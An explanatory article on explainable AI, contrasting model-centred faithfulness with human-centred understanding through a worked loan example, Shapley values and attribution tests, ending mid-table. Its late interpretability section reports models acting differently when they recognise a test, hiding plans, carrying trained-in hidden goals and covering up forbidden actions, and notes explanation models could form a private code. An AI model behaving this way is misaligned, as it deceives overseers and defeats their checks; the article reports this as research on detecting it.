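# Explainability as a Property of the Model and as Understanding in the User

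## What do the two sides mean by explainability?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Explainability is the umbrella term for whatever makes that behaviour understandable. Interest in XAI has grown with machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A bank, for instance, can fit a model to the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. Even if the estimates are good, people who rely on the model, are responsible for it or are affected by its decisions often want to know why it produced a particular result. But a large model can contain millions or billions of fitted numbers, far too many for anyone to read.

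Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation successful. On the model-centred view, an explanation succeeds when it correctly describes how the model produces its outputs. Engineers tend to hold this view, as do the specialists who validate models before a company uses them. On the human-centred view, an explanation succeeds when a particular person understands, judges or acts better because of it. This view comes from cognitive science, human factors and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, write that explainability "is not intrinsic to the model" and that someone can see every part of a system and still not understand it.

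### A refused loan

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, shows how the two views come apart. Suppose a bank scores each applicant with the formula

z = 1.0 + 0.2H − 2.0U − 0.8M

where H is the applicant's years of credit history, U is the share of their credit limit they are using, and M is the number of payments they have missed. The bank converts the score into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^−z), and approves the loan if that probability is at least 0.70. Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression, and real lenders use it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models this way and cites interpretability as a reason.

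One applicant has two years of history, uses 90% of the limit and has never missed a payment. So z = 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.8 − 0 = −0.4, the probability is 0.40, and the bank refuses the loan. What would count as explaining the refusal?

Someone who validates models for the bank would probably explain the decision with arithmetic. The score starts at 1.0, the credit history adds 0.4, the heavy use of credit subtracts 1.8, and missed payments change nothing. Approval needs a score of about 0.85, and this applicant has −0.4. Every number is correct, and the explanation includes everything the model used.

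A designer working on the bank's letters might instead write, "You are using 90% of your credit limit. If you had been using 27%, and nothing else were different, we would have approved the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change to the input would have changed the decision. It is also true, since the probability is just above 0.70 at 27% and just below it at 28%. It mentions no weights or exponentials, and it gives the applicant something to do. A validator could fairly call it incomplete, because a credit history of about eight and a quarter years would also have led to approval, with no change in borrowing.

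The two answers differ partly because they respond to different questions. Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about what users ask of AI products and sorted the questions into nine categories, including "Why", "Why not" and "How to be that", which means how to get a different result. The arithmetic answers "Why", while the letter answers "How to be that". A human-centred researcher would also want to know what the applicant took from the letter. If the applicant now believes that 27% guarantees approval at any bank in any year, the letter has failed by that standard, even though each sentence in it is correct.

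### The working vocabulary

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The loan formula is simple, but it is a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret. An interpretable model is one whose designers have constrained its form so that a person can in principle follow its computation directly. A post-hoc explanation is an account produced by analysing a model after training. One common type, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the output. If zero is the starting point for every input, anyone with the loan formula can read off the shares: +0.4, −1.8 and 0. For a large neural network, analysts have to estimate these numbers, and the estimates can be wrong.

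Simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict the model's output, with or without an explanation. Lipton's demanding version requires that a person be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the idea into experimental tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what change would alter it.

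A second applicant has five years of history, 20% of the limit in use and one missed payment. The score is 0.8 and the probability 0.69, so the bank refuses. A reader who knows only the letter about 27% would expect the bank to approve. A reader with the formula can predict the refusal by doing some algebra, but only because there are three inputs. Lipton points out that linear models, rule lists and decision trees all stop being simulatable when they grow large enough, at which point a compact neural network might be easier to follow.

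Two further terms are central to the dispute. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it seems convincing to a person. Suppose the bank's letter had given the applicant's low income as the reason for its decision. Many people would find that reasonable, but the formula contains no income term, so the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often confusing the two, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The worst case may be when the explanation is persuasive but false.

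They also argue against measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with it. In their fictional example, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. In less extreme cases, too, an explanation can help a person do a task for reasons unrelated to how accurately it describes the model. An accurate explanation can also be unhelpful. A letter telling the applicant that the bank would have approved the same application with nine years of credit history is faithful to the formula but useless to a person who needs the money this month.

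### From expert systems to deep learning

The two standards predate machine learning's current success. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules obtained from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of the researchers behind it, recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984) that its explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule being considered in LISP, the system's programming language. The team then realised that showing physicians the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. Later versions let users type WHY repeatedly to move up the chain of reasoning towards the program's main goal, or HOW to move down its branches.

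These explanations were faithful almost by construction, but they still disappointed. MYCIN had a rule that an infected patient living in California's San Joaquin Valley might have a fungal infection. The program could show the rule, but it had no information about why living there mattered. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, concluded more generally that translating a program's code or its execution into English can tell users what it did, but not why that was reasonable. According to the history in Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, builders had accepted by the mid-1980s that a summary of the inner workings might be true but not what the user wanted to know, or not comprehensible at all.

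In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) ask for both fidelity to the system and understanding in the user, without treating the two as opposed. Their list of requirements begins with fidelity, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. It also includes sensitivity to the user's knowledge and goals, and the ability to try again when the user does not follow.

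Then expert systems fell out of favour, and research on explaining them shrank too. Mueller and colleagues call the roughly two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter". The abbreviation XAI dates from this period; *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits it to van Lent and colleagues in 2004. Research revived in the 2010s with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. These models had no hand-written rules to translate, so even the kind of explanation that had failed MYCIN's users was now hard to produce.

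DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the revival and gave it its name. It announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven teams working on explainable models and the interfaces that present them, and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation. They hold that researchers have to judge explanations by how they help users, which means running experiments with people, though they concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient.

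Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), who come from human factors psychology, object in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that XAI projects often start and end with an algorithm and never check whether it helps anyone, ignoring some 40 years of work on users. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. In 56% of the papers, researchers claimed to have evaluated faithfulness, and in 11% they included a user study. The language model agreed with human readers on only 88% of a small sample of answers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is too wide to be explained by such errors. The survey also left out HCI venues, where user studies are more common, so it documents a division of labour between research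 communities as much as a neglect of users.

### The same words for different things

The division is harder to see because writers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly and "explainable" for the practice of building a second model to account for a black box, which Rudin opposes for high-stakes decisions. DARPA, by contrast, chose "explainable" over "interpretable" to signal an interest in human understanding and the psychology behind it. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a person in understandable terms. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) places interpretability in the structure of the model, so that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the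 gravitational constant.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, as would 7 of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). HCI researchers often prefer a third word, "intelligibility". Lipton concluded in 2016 that the term "interpretability" covered several different ideas, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accuses some defenders of the field of using the ambiguity to avoid criticism. This accusation concerns motives and is hard to check. The practical problem is easier to see, because a team that shortens a list of rules and a team that helps doctors catch more errors can both report that they improved interpretability.

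### Talking past each other

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, suggest that at least part of the disagreement is a "semantic misalignment". They argue that machine-learning researchers stress faithfulness because they picture an engineer like themselves who wants to find out what the model is doing in order to fix it. HCI researchers stress intelligibility, meaning how well the intended user can understand the explanation, because they picture a teacher, a patient or a borrower. Both groups want people to understand AI, but because they have different users in mind, they sometimes misunderstand each other without noticing.

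This interpretation is based on definitions and habits rather than an experiment, but it fits the loan case well. The validator and the letter-writer agree on the facts, and most of their argument would disappear if each named the reader they had in mind.

Most post-hoc explanations approximate the model, and the communities still disagree about how much approximation is acceptable. Liao and Varshney defend it as a kind of translation between what a model encodes and what a person knows, and think it can suffice for some purposes if developers are open about its limits. Rudin would not call such an approximation an explanation. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) warns that HCI research can favour accounts that feel intuitive but miss the model's true logic. Agreeing on vocabulary will not settle whether the bank may send a simpler explanation that is right for most applicants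 and wrong for a few, because that depends on what the bank owes those few. Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation needs some minimum of both faithfulness and intelligibility, but not perfect faithfulness in every setting.

The two views do not divide neatly between companies concerned with the model and academics concerned with the public. Rudin, among the best-known advocates of interpretable models, is a professor at Duke University. Liao and Varshney wrote their case for the human-centred view at Microsoft Research and IBM Research, and the interviews with designers come from Liao's time at IBM. A researcher can also draw on both views. Rudin's definition allows that a model may count as interpretable because its constrained form makes it "useful to someone". Rudin also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research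 and researchers at Google, Bosch, eBay and Amazon. They treat explainability as more than a property of the model alone, and hold that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough.

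## What makes a description of a model rigorous?

Anyone who calls an explanation faithful is making a factual claim about a model and should be able to support it. People who hold the model-centred view either build a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, or explain an existing black box and test the explanation against it. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions require an interpretable model.

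### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

A post-hoc explanation is often a small model that analysts fit to imitate a large one. Rudin argues that such an imitation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched a bank's black-box model on every possible input, it would be the same function in a readable form, and the bank could make its decisions with the explanation instead. So if the bank still needs the black box, the two must differ for some applicants, and the explanation is false for those applicants.

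Rudin argues that even a small gap between an explanation and the black box matters. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and a person who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot rely on it at all. This argument is weaker for the bank than for the applicant, because the bank can run both models on the same application and compare the results. But matching results don't show whether both models based them on the same factors.

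Rudin's best example of this problem is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race mattered in their model even after they accounted for age and criminal history, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and that race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data. A linear imitation could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. (An accurate description of the formula would not settle whether the scores treat black defendants fairly.) Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

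The argument works against imitations that produce a prediction for every input, but many explanations are meant to do less. The bank's letter about 27%, for example, is true but incomplete, and it could not replace the model. Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations can leave out so much that they make no sense. That is often fair, but how much an explanation can leave out depends on what the reader needs it for.

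An explanation can also match a black box everywhere and still be useless as a replacement. Many neural networks are made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is a set of linear formulas, each of which applies in its own region of the possible inputs. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) describes a toolkit called Aletheia that recovers these formulas from a trained network. The result is a post-hoc account with no error, but if the network has ten thousand regions, the reader has ten thousand formulas to read. Rudin's logic still holds, since the account equals the model, but being exact does not make the account readable.

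### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model is only practical if one exists that predicts well enough. Many researchers assume that such a model usually doesn't exist. DARPA's announcement of its Explainable AI programme included a chart on which accuracy fell as explainability rose. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

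Rudin's claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, though people sometimes state it more broadly. In practice, this means tables whose columns are meaningful by themselves, such as years of credit history. Rudin writes that once analysts have prepared such data properly, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models such as deep neural networks and simple ones such as logistic regression.

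An algorithm called CORELS produced a model from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two models have similar rates of true and false positives on the Florida data. The COMPAS questionnaire is also so long that, by Rudin's calculation, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error.

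Another example comes from credit scoring. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the competition's data. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The choice of algorithm changed performance there by at most 1%, but interpretability improved the predictions significantly because the researchers could read the results, find mistakes in the data and try again.

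These cases support the claim, though all three come from Rudin's own work. The comparison with COMPAS is also limited evidence, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It shows that three rules match an established product, but that product may predict much less accurately than the best possible black box. Rudin does cite other studies in which interpretable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning. Sudjianto and Zhang agree that banks should prefer interpretable models, but they write that the classical ones have relatively limited predictive performance on complex data.

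Rudin gives a theoretical reason to hope that a simple model can also be accurate. Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture, not a guarantee for any particular dataset.

Finding the simple model can also be hard work. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

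(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

The case is much weaker for images, where deep learning is far more accurate and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. They were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, and the comparisons actually determine the answer. But the network learns its own measure of similarity between image patches, so the reader can see which patches matched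 but not why.

### Putting the explanation into the model

The best-known family of interpretable models that can go beyond straight lines is the generalized additive model, or GAM. Its formula is

g(μ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here μ is the expected outcome, x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that depends on one input. The function g converts μ to a convenient scale. For a loan, μ is the probability of repayment and g(μ) is ln(μ/(1 − μ)), which is the score z. The bank's formula is the simplest kind of GAM, in which every curve is a straight line.

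A more flexible GAM could fit curves in place of those straight lines. The benefit of a longer credit history might level off after ten years, or credit use might do no harm until the borrower reached half the limit. A validator could print the three curves on one page. Together with the constant, they would be the whole model, so there would be no second model to compare with it.

However, a plain GAM cannot represent inputs that modify each other's effects. For example, a missed payment should perhaps count for more when the applicant has a short history. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs, f(H, M), and plot it as a heat map, but a term for three inputs is hard to draw. GAMI-Net, a model that Sudjianto and Zhang recommend, learns each curve and heat map with its own small neural network. It keeps only the most useful ones, includes a pair only if the model already uses at least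 one of its inputs, and separates each pair's joint effect from the individual effects of its two inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang report that its accuracy is competitive with standard machine-learning models.

Sudjianto and Zhang worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, and they treat interpretability as a list of constraints on a model's form. The main ones look like this when applied to the loan:

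| Constraint | What it requires | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Inputs contribute separately | A missed payment costs 0.8 whatever the credit use |
| Sparsity | Few inputs or components | Three inputs |
| Linearity | Straight-line effects | Each year of history adds 0.2 |
| Smoothness | No sudden jumps | Moving from 49% to 50% of the limit barely changes the score |
| Monotonicity | An effect runs in only one direction | Another missed payment never raises the score |
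| Near-orthogonality | Any composites of several inputs overlap little | The formula has no composites |

They rate model types from one to four stars, both for explaining a single decision and for explaining the model as a whole. Generalized linear models, the family that includes the loan formula, get four stars on both, and GAMs get three and a half. A decision tree gets four stars for single decisions but two and a half overall, which makes sense, because following one applicant down a tree is much easier than summarising all its branches. The ratings are the judgement of two experienced modellers, who did not test whether other people understand these models.

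Validators want the constraints because they have to assess what banks call conceptual soundness, which means whether a model makes sense as well as whether it predicts. For example, Sudjianto and Zhang say that a worse credit score should go with a higher probability of default. In an additive model, a validator can check this kind of relationship by looking at the curve for each variable. If the predicted risk of default fell between the third and fourth missed payments, the validator would notice, and might discover that the training data contained only a handful of borrowers with four missed payments, most of whom happened to repay. In a black box, the same quirk could go undetected for years. A developer can rule it out from the start by imposing monotonicity.

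Sudjianto and Zhang say the difficulty of this kind of check has been a major obstacle to using deep neural networks for credit risk. To show a way around it, they trained a very small network, with two layers of five units each, on 16,000 mortgage records and used Aletheia to break it into linear formulas that a validator could inspect. This was more a demonstration than a realistic test. Fewer than 1% of the original records were defaults, but they used equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults to keep the illustration simple.

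Even when a model is easy to read, its curves describe the model, not borrowers. The loan formula subtracts 0.8 for each missed payment, but this does not explain why people who miss payments tend to default.

### Dividing up a decision with Shapley values

When a bank already has a complicated model, it can use feature attribution to explain individual decisions. Shapley values are the form of attribution with the strongest mathematical credentials. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way of dividing a payoff among people who had earned it together. In machine learning the inputs take the place of the people and the model's output takes the place of the payoff. The share of input i is

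φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are "present". The second bracket is therefore the difference that adding input i makes, and the first bracket weights these differences so that the result is an average over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Shapley proved that no other method of division satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, one of which is that the shares must add up exactly to the total.

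To apply this to the loan, someone has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. A common choice is to replace it with an average value. Suppose the average applicant has eight years of history, uses 40% of the limit and has half a missed payment, which gives a score of 1.4. The refused applicant scored −0.4, so there is a difference of −1.8 to divide up:

- credit history: 0.2 × (2 − 8) = −1.2
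- credit use: −2.0 × (0.9 − 0.4) = −1.0
- missed payments: −0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.4

The score is additive, so averaging over the orders in which the features are changed has no effect. The order does matter if the bank wants to explain the probability of repayment. Changing credit use from the average value to the applicant's lowers that probability by 20 percentage points if history is still average, and by 24 points if history has already been changed. Averaging over all the orders gives −26 points for history, −22 for credit use and +8 for missed payments, which add up to the fall from 80% to 40%.

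The choice of comparison matters more than the averaging. If we measure from zero, the same applicant's credit history contributes +0.4 and credit use contributes −1.8. If we measure from the average applicant, credit history counts against the applicant more than any other input. Both sets of numbers are exact descriptions of the same three-input formula. They differ because the applicant's two years of history is better than none but worse than the average of eight. The contribution of credit history is therefore undefined until someone chooses a comparison, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

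A model with twenty inputs has more than a million possible sets S, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Swapping inputs one at a time can also create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and a black box may give them strange scores. The fairness conditions only ensure that the software divides v correctly, so a division can satisfy them even if v was a poor choice of what to divide.

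### When attribution methods disagree

Shapley values compete with several other methods. One of the simplest is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly. Another multiplies the gradient by the input's value. For the refused applicant's score, the three methods put the inputs in three different orders:

| Method | Credit history | Credit use | Missed payments | Most important first |
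|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.2 | −2.0 | −0.8 | use, missed payments, history |
| Gradient × input | +0.4 | −1.8 | 0 | use, history, missed payments |
| Shapley, against the average | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 | history, use, missed payments |

The gradient also depends on the units. If the bank recorded credit use as a percentage (90) instead of a fraction (0.9), the slope would shrink from −2.0 to −0.02, and credit use would rank last instead of first.

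Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. Most interviewees minded if methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the raw numbers differed, since different methods use different scales. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

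Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both explanations, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. In the loan table, the gradient's top two features are credit use and missed payments, while the Shapley top two are credit history and credit use. They share one feature of two, so feature agreement is 0.5. Rank agreement is 0 because credit use is first in one list and second in the other.

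They then compared six popular methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS would rate that person high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, they compared each method's top eleven words, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single decision, agreed closely with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, when both scored patches of a picture (a rank correlation of 0.90). Between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, the correlation was only 0.001.

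Error may well explain some of the disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to approximate, so that different methods produce "differently false explanations", and they found similar or greater disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression. But the methods also disagree about the loan formula, which has nothing to approximate. Their results on the COMPAS data suggest that the methods were also answering different questions. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change, while the other two measure how much each input contributed.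 An engineer could reasonably want either, but someone reading a report that only lists "the most important factors" cannot tell which one it contains.

People seem to guess when explanations conflict. When researchers showed about two dozen practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses indicated either an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or no idea how to choose. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants picked it about two-thirds of the time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so explanations would still need to be checked against the model.

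### Checking an explanation without asking anyone

A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. DeYoung and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, defined two measures that researchers now use widely:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the full text, r is the part the explanation highlights, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. High comprehensiveness suggests that the model needed the highlighted words, and sufficiency near zero suggests that those words alone were enough.

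In the loan example, the model gives the refused applicant a 60% chance of failing to repay. If the test removes an input by setting it to the average, removing credit use lowers this to 35% and removing credit history lowers it to 31%. History therefore looks slightly more important, as the Shapley values indicated. If the test instead sets the input to zero, removing credit use lowers the figure to 20%, but removing history raises it to 69%, because an applicant with no history is a worse risk than one with two years. Credit use now looks much more important. An attribution scores better when it defines absence the same way the test does, so the test cannot be used to decide which definition is right.

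Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the key words are cut from a sentence, a model may change its answer because the sentence is no longer normal English, whether or not those words mattered before. One remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), is to delete the features and retrain the model without them. But this tests a new model rather than the one in use, and if two features carry similar information and one is deleted, the new model can rely on the other. As Krishna and colleagues point out, people who use post-hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they could not retrain it.

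Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew its saliency maps. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Randomising the weights removed what the network had learned about the objects in the pictures, so a map that reflected this learning should have changed. Maps from plain gradients did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same even after the network's higher layers were randomised, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. Rudin similarly observes that, for a photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of evidence for "transverse flute".

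The randomisation test is good at catching bad methods, but passing it proves little. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass, because its picture would change on every run. The result can also depend on how researchers measure the similarity of two maps.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject judging explanations by asking people which are best. A person who rates an explanation generally doesn't know what the model computed, and so can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason. The rating therefore measures plausibility. For the same reason, they object to scoring explanations against answers that people prepared in advance. In a case Rudin describes, researchers found that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared on the image and indicated the type of machine. A faithful explanation would highlight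 that word. A radiologist would mark the patient's lungs, so a test that used the radiologist's marks as the right answer would give a higher score to an explanation that hid the flaw.

Jacovi and Goldberg are equally unwilling to assume that an interpretable model's explanation of itself is faithful. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that gives each word a weight. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others showed that they might not reflect the model's reasoning. An additive model's curves are faithful because the model calculates its output from them, but a readable part of a larger model may not show how the whole model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unrealistic to demand perfect faithfulness, and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

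A test that uses no human ratings still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as removing an input, which applicant to compare with and how similar two maps must be.

### Large neural networks

No known GAM or rule list could replace the neural networks behind today's chatbots. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report some progress on inherently interpretable models but see no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has cited opacity as a reason many high-stakes financial applications don't use AI at all.

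Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the ambitious version of this goal as reading a network the way a programmer reads a computer program. In one sense, developers already have a perfectly faithful description, because they have every number in the network, but they lack a way to divide those numbers into meaningful parts.

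Individual neurons often seem to be the wrong parts, since the same neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first one's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. This brings back Rudin's problem, because the second network only imitates the first one's activity. Nanda and colleagues report that such methods have a significant approximation error that "shows no signs of going away".

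Turner and colleagues add that even a perfect list of features would not be enough. Features must share limited space in the network, which can create strong connections between features that are never active together. In an earlier study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens, the word fragments such models process. Someone who read the weights like a program might give these connections a role they never play.

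Partial understanding has still proved useful. Researchers have found language models planning ahead without stating the plan in their output, and have extracted hidden goals that other researchers had trained into a model. Nanda and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signal for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the signal by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team has since given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now judges its methods by whether they help with specific tasks.

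Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this pessimism rests on a misreading of the early evidence. InceptionV1, an image model that shaped the field's views, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without a larger model or different training data. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study networks directly instead of through imitations that introduce errors. They would still have to show that their descriptions of neurons predict what the network does, because a neuron could seem easy to interpret only because its description is plausible.

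Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to favouring work likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult, and partial answers have become more urgent. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so what they do write may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to that behaviour.

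One of the team's newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the information. The method meets Jacovi and Goldberg's condition because it involves no human judge. But the two models could in principle develop a private code, in which a sentence helps rebuild the pattern without meaning what a human reader takes it to mean. The researchers acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they used independent methods to corroborate the tool's findings when they audited Claude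 Opus 4.6 before its release. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

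## What must an explanation do for the person who receives it?

An exact description of a model can still leave out what its readers wanted to know, as the builders of MYCIN discovered. People who hold the human-centred view therefore start with what people want to know when they ask why, and how a developer can tell whether an explanation has answered them.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller complains that most explainable AI (XAI) researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful, a problem Miller calls "the inmates running the asylum". The survey's main findings are that people explain an event by comparing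 it with something that didn't happen, pick out one or two causes, prefer causes to statistics, and adapt their explanations to the listener.

### Fact and foil

Someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but the answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

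The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) proposed that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil. Suppose a program labels a picture as a beetle (the fact) when the user expected a fly (the foil). Both have six legs, so the number of legs doesn't explain why the program chose beetle over fly. The number of eyes does, because the picture shows two and a fly has five in Miller's simplified table of species.

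The refused loan applicant, who has two years of credit history, uses 90% of the limit and has never missed a payment, could have at least three foils in mind:

| Question | Comparison | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|
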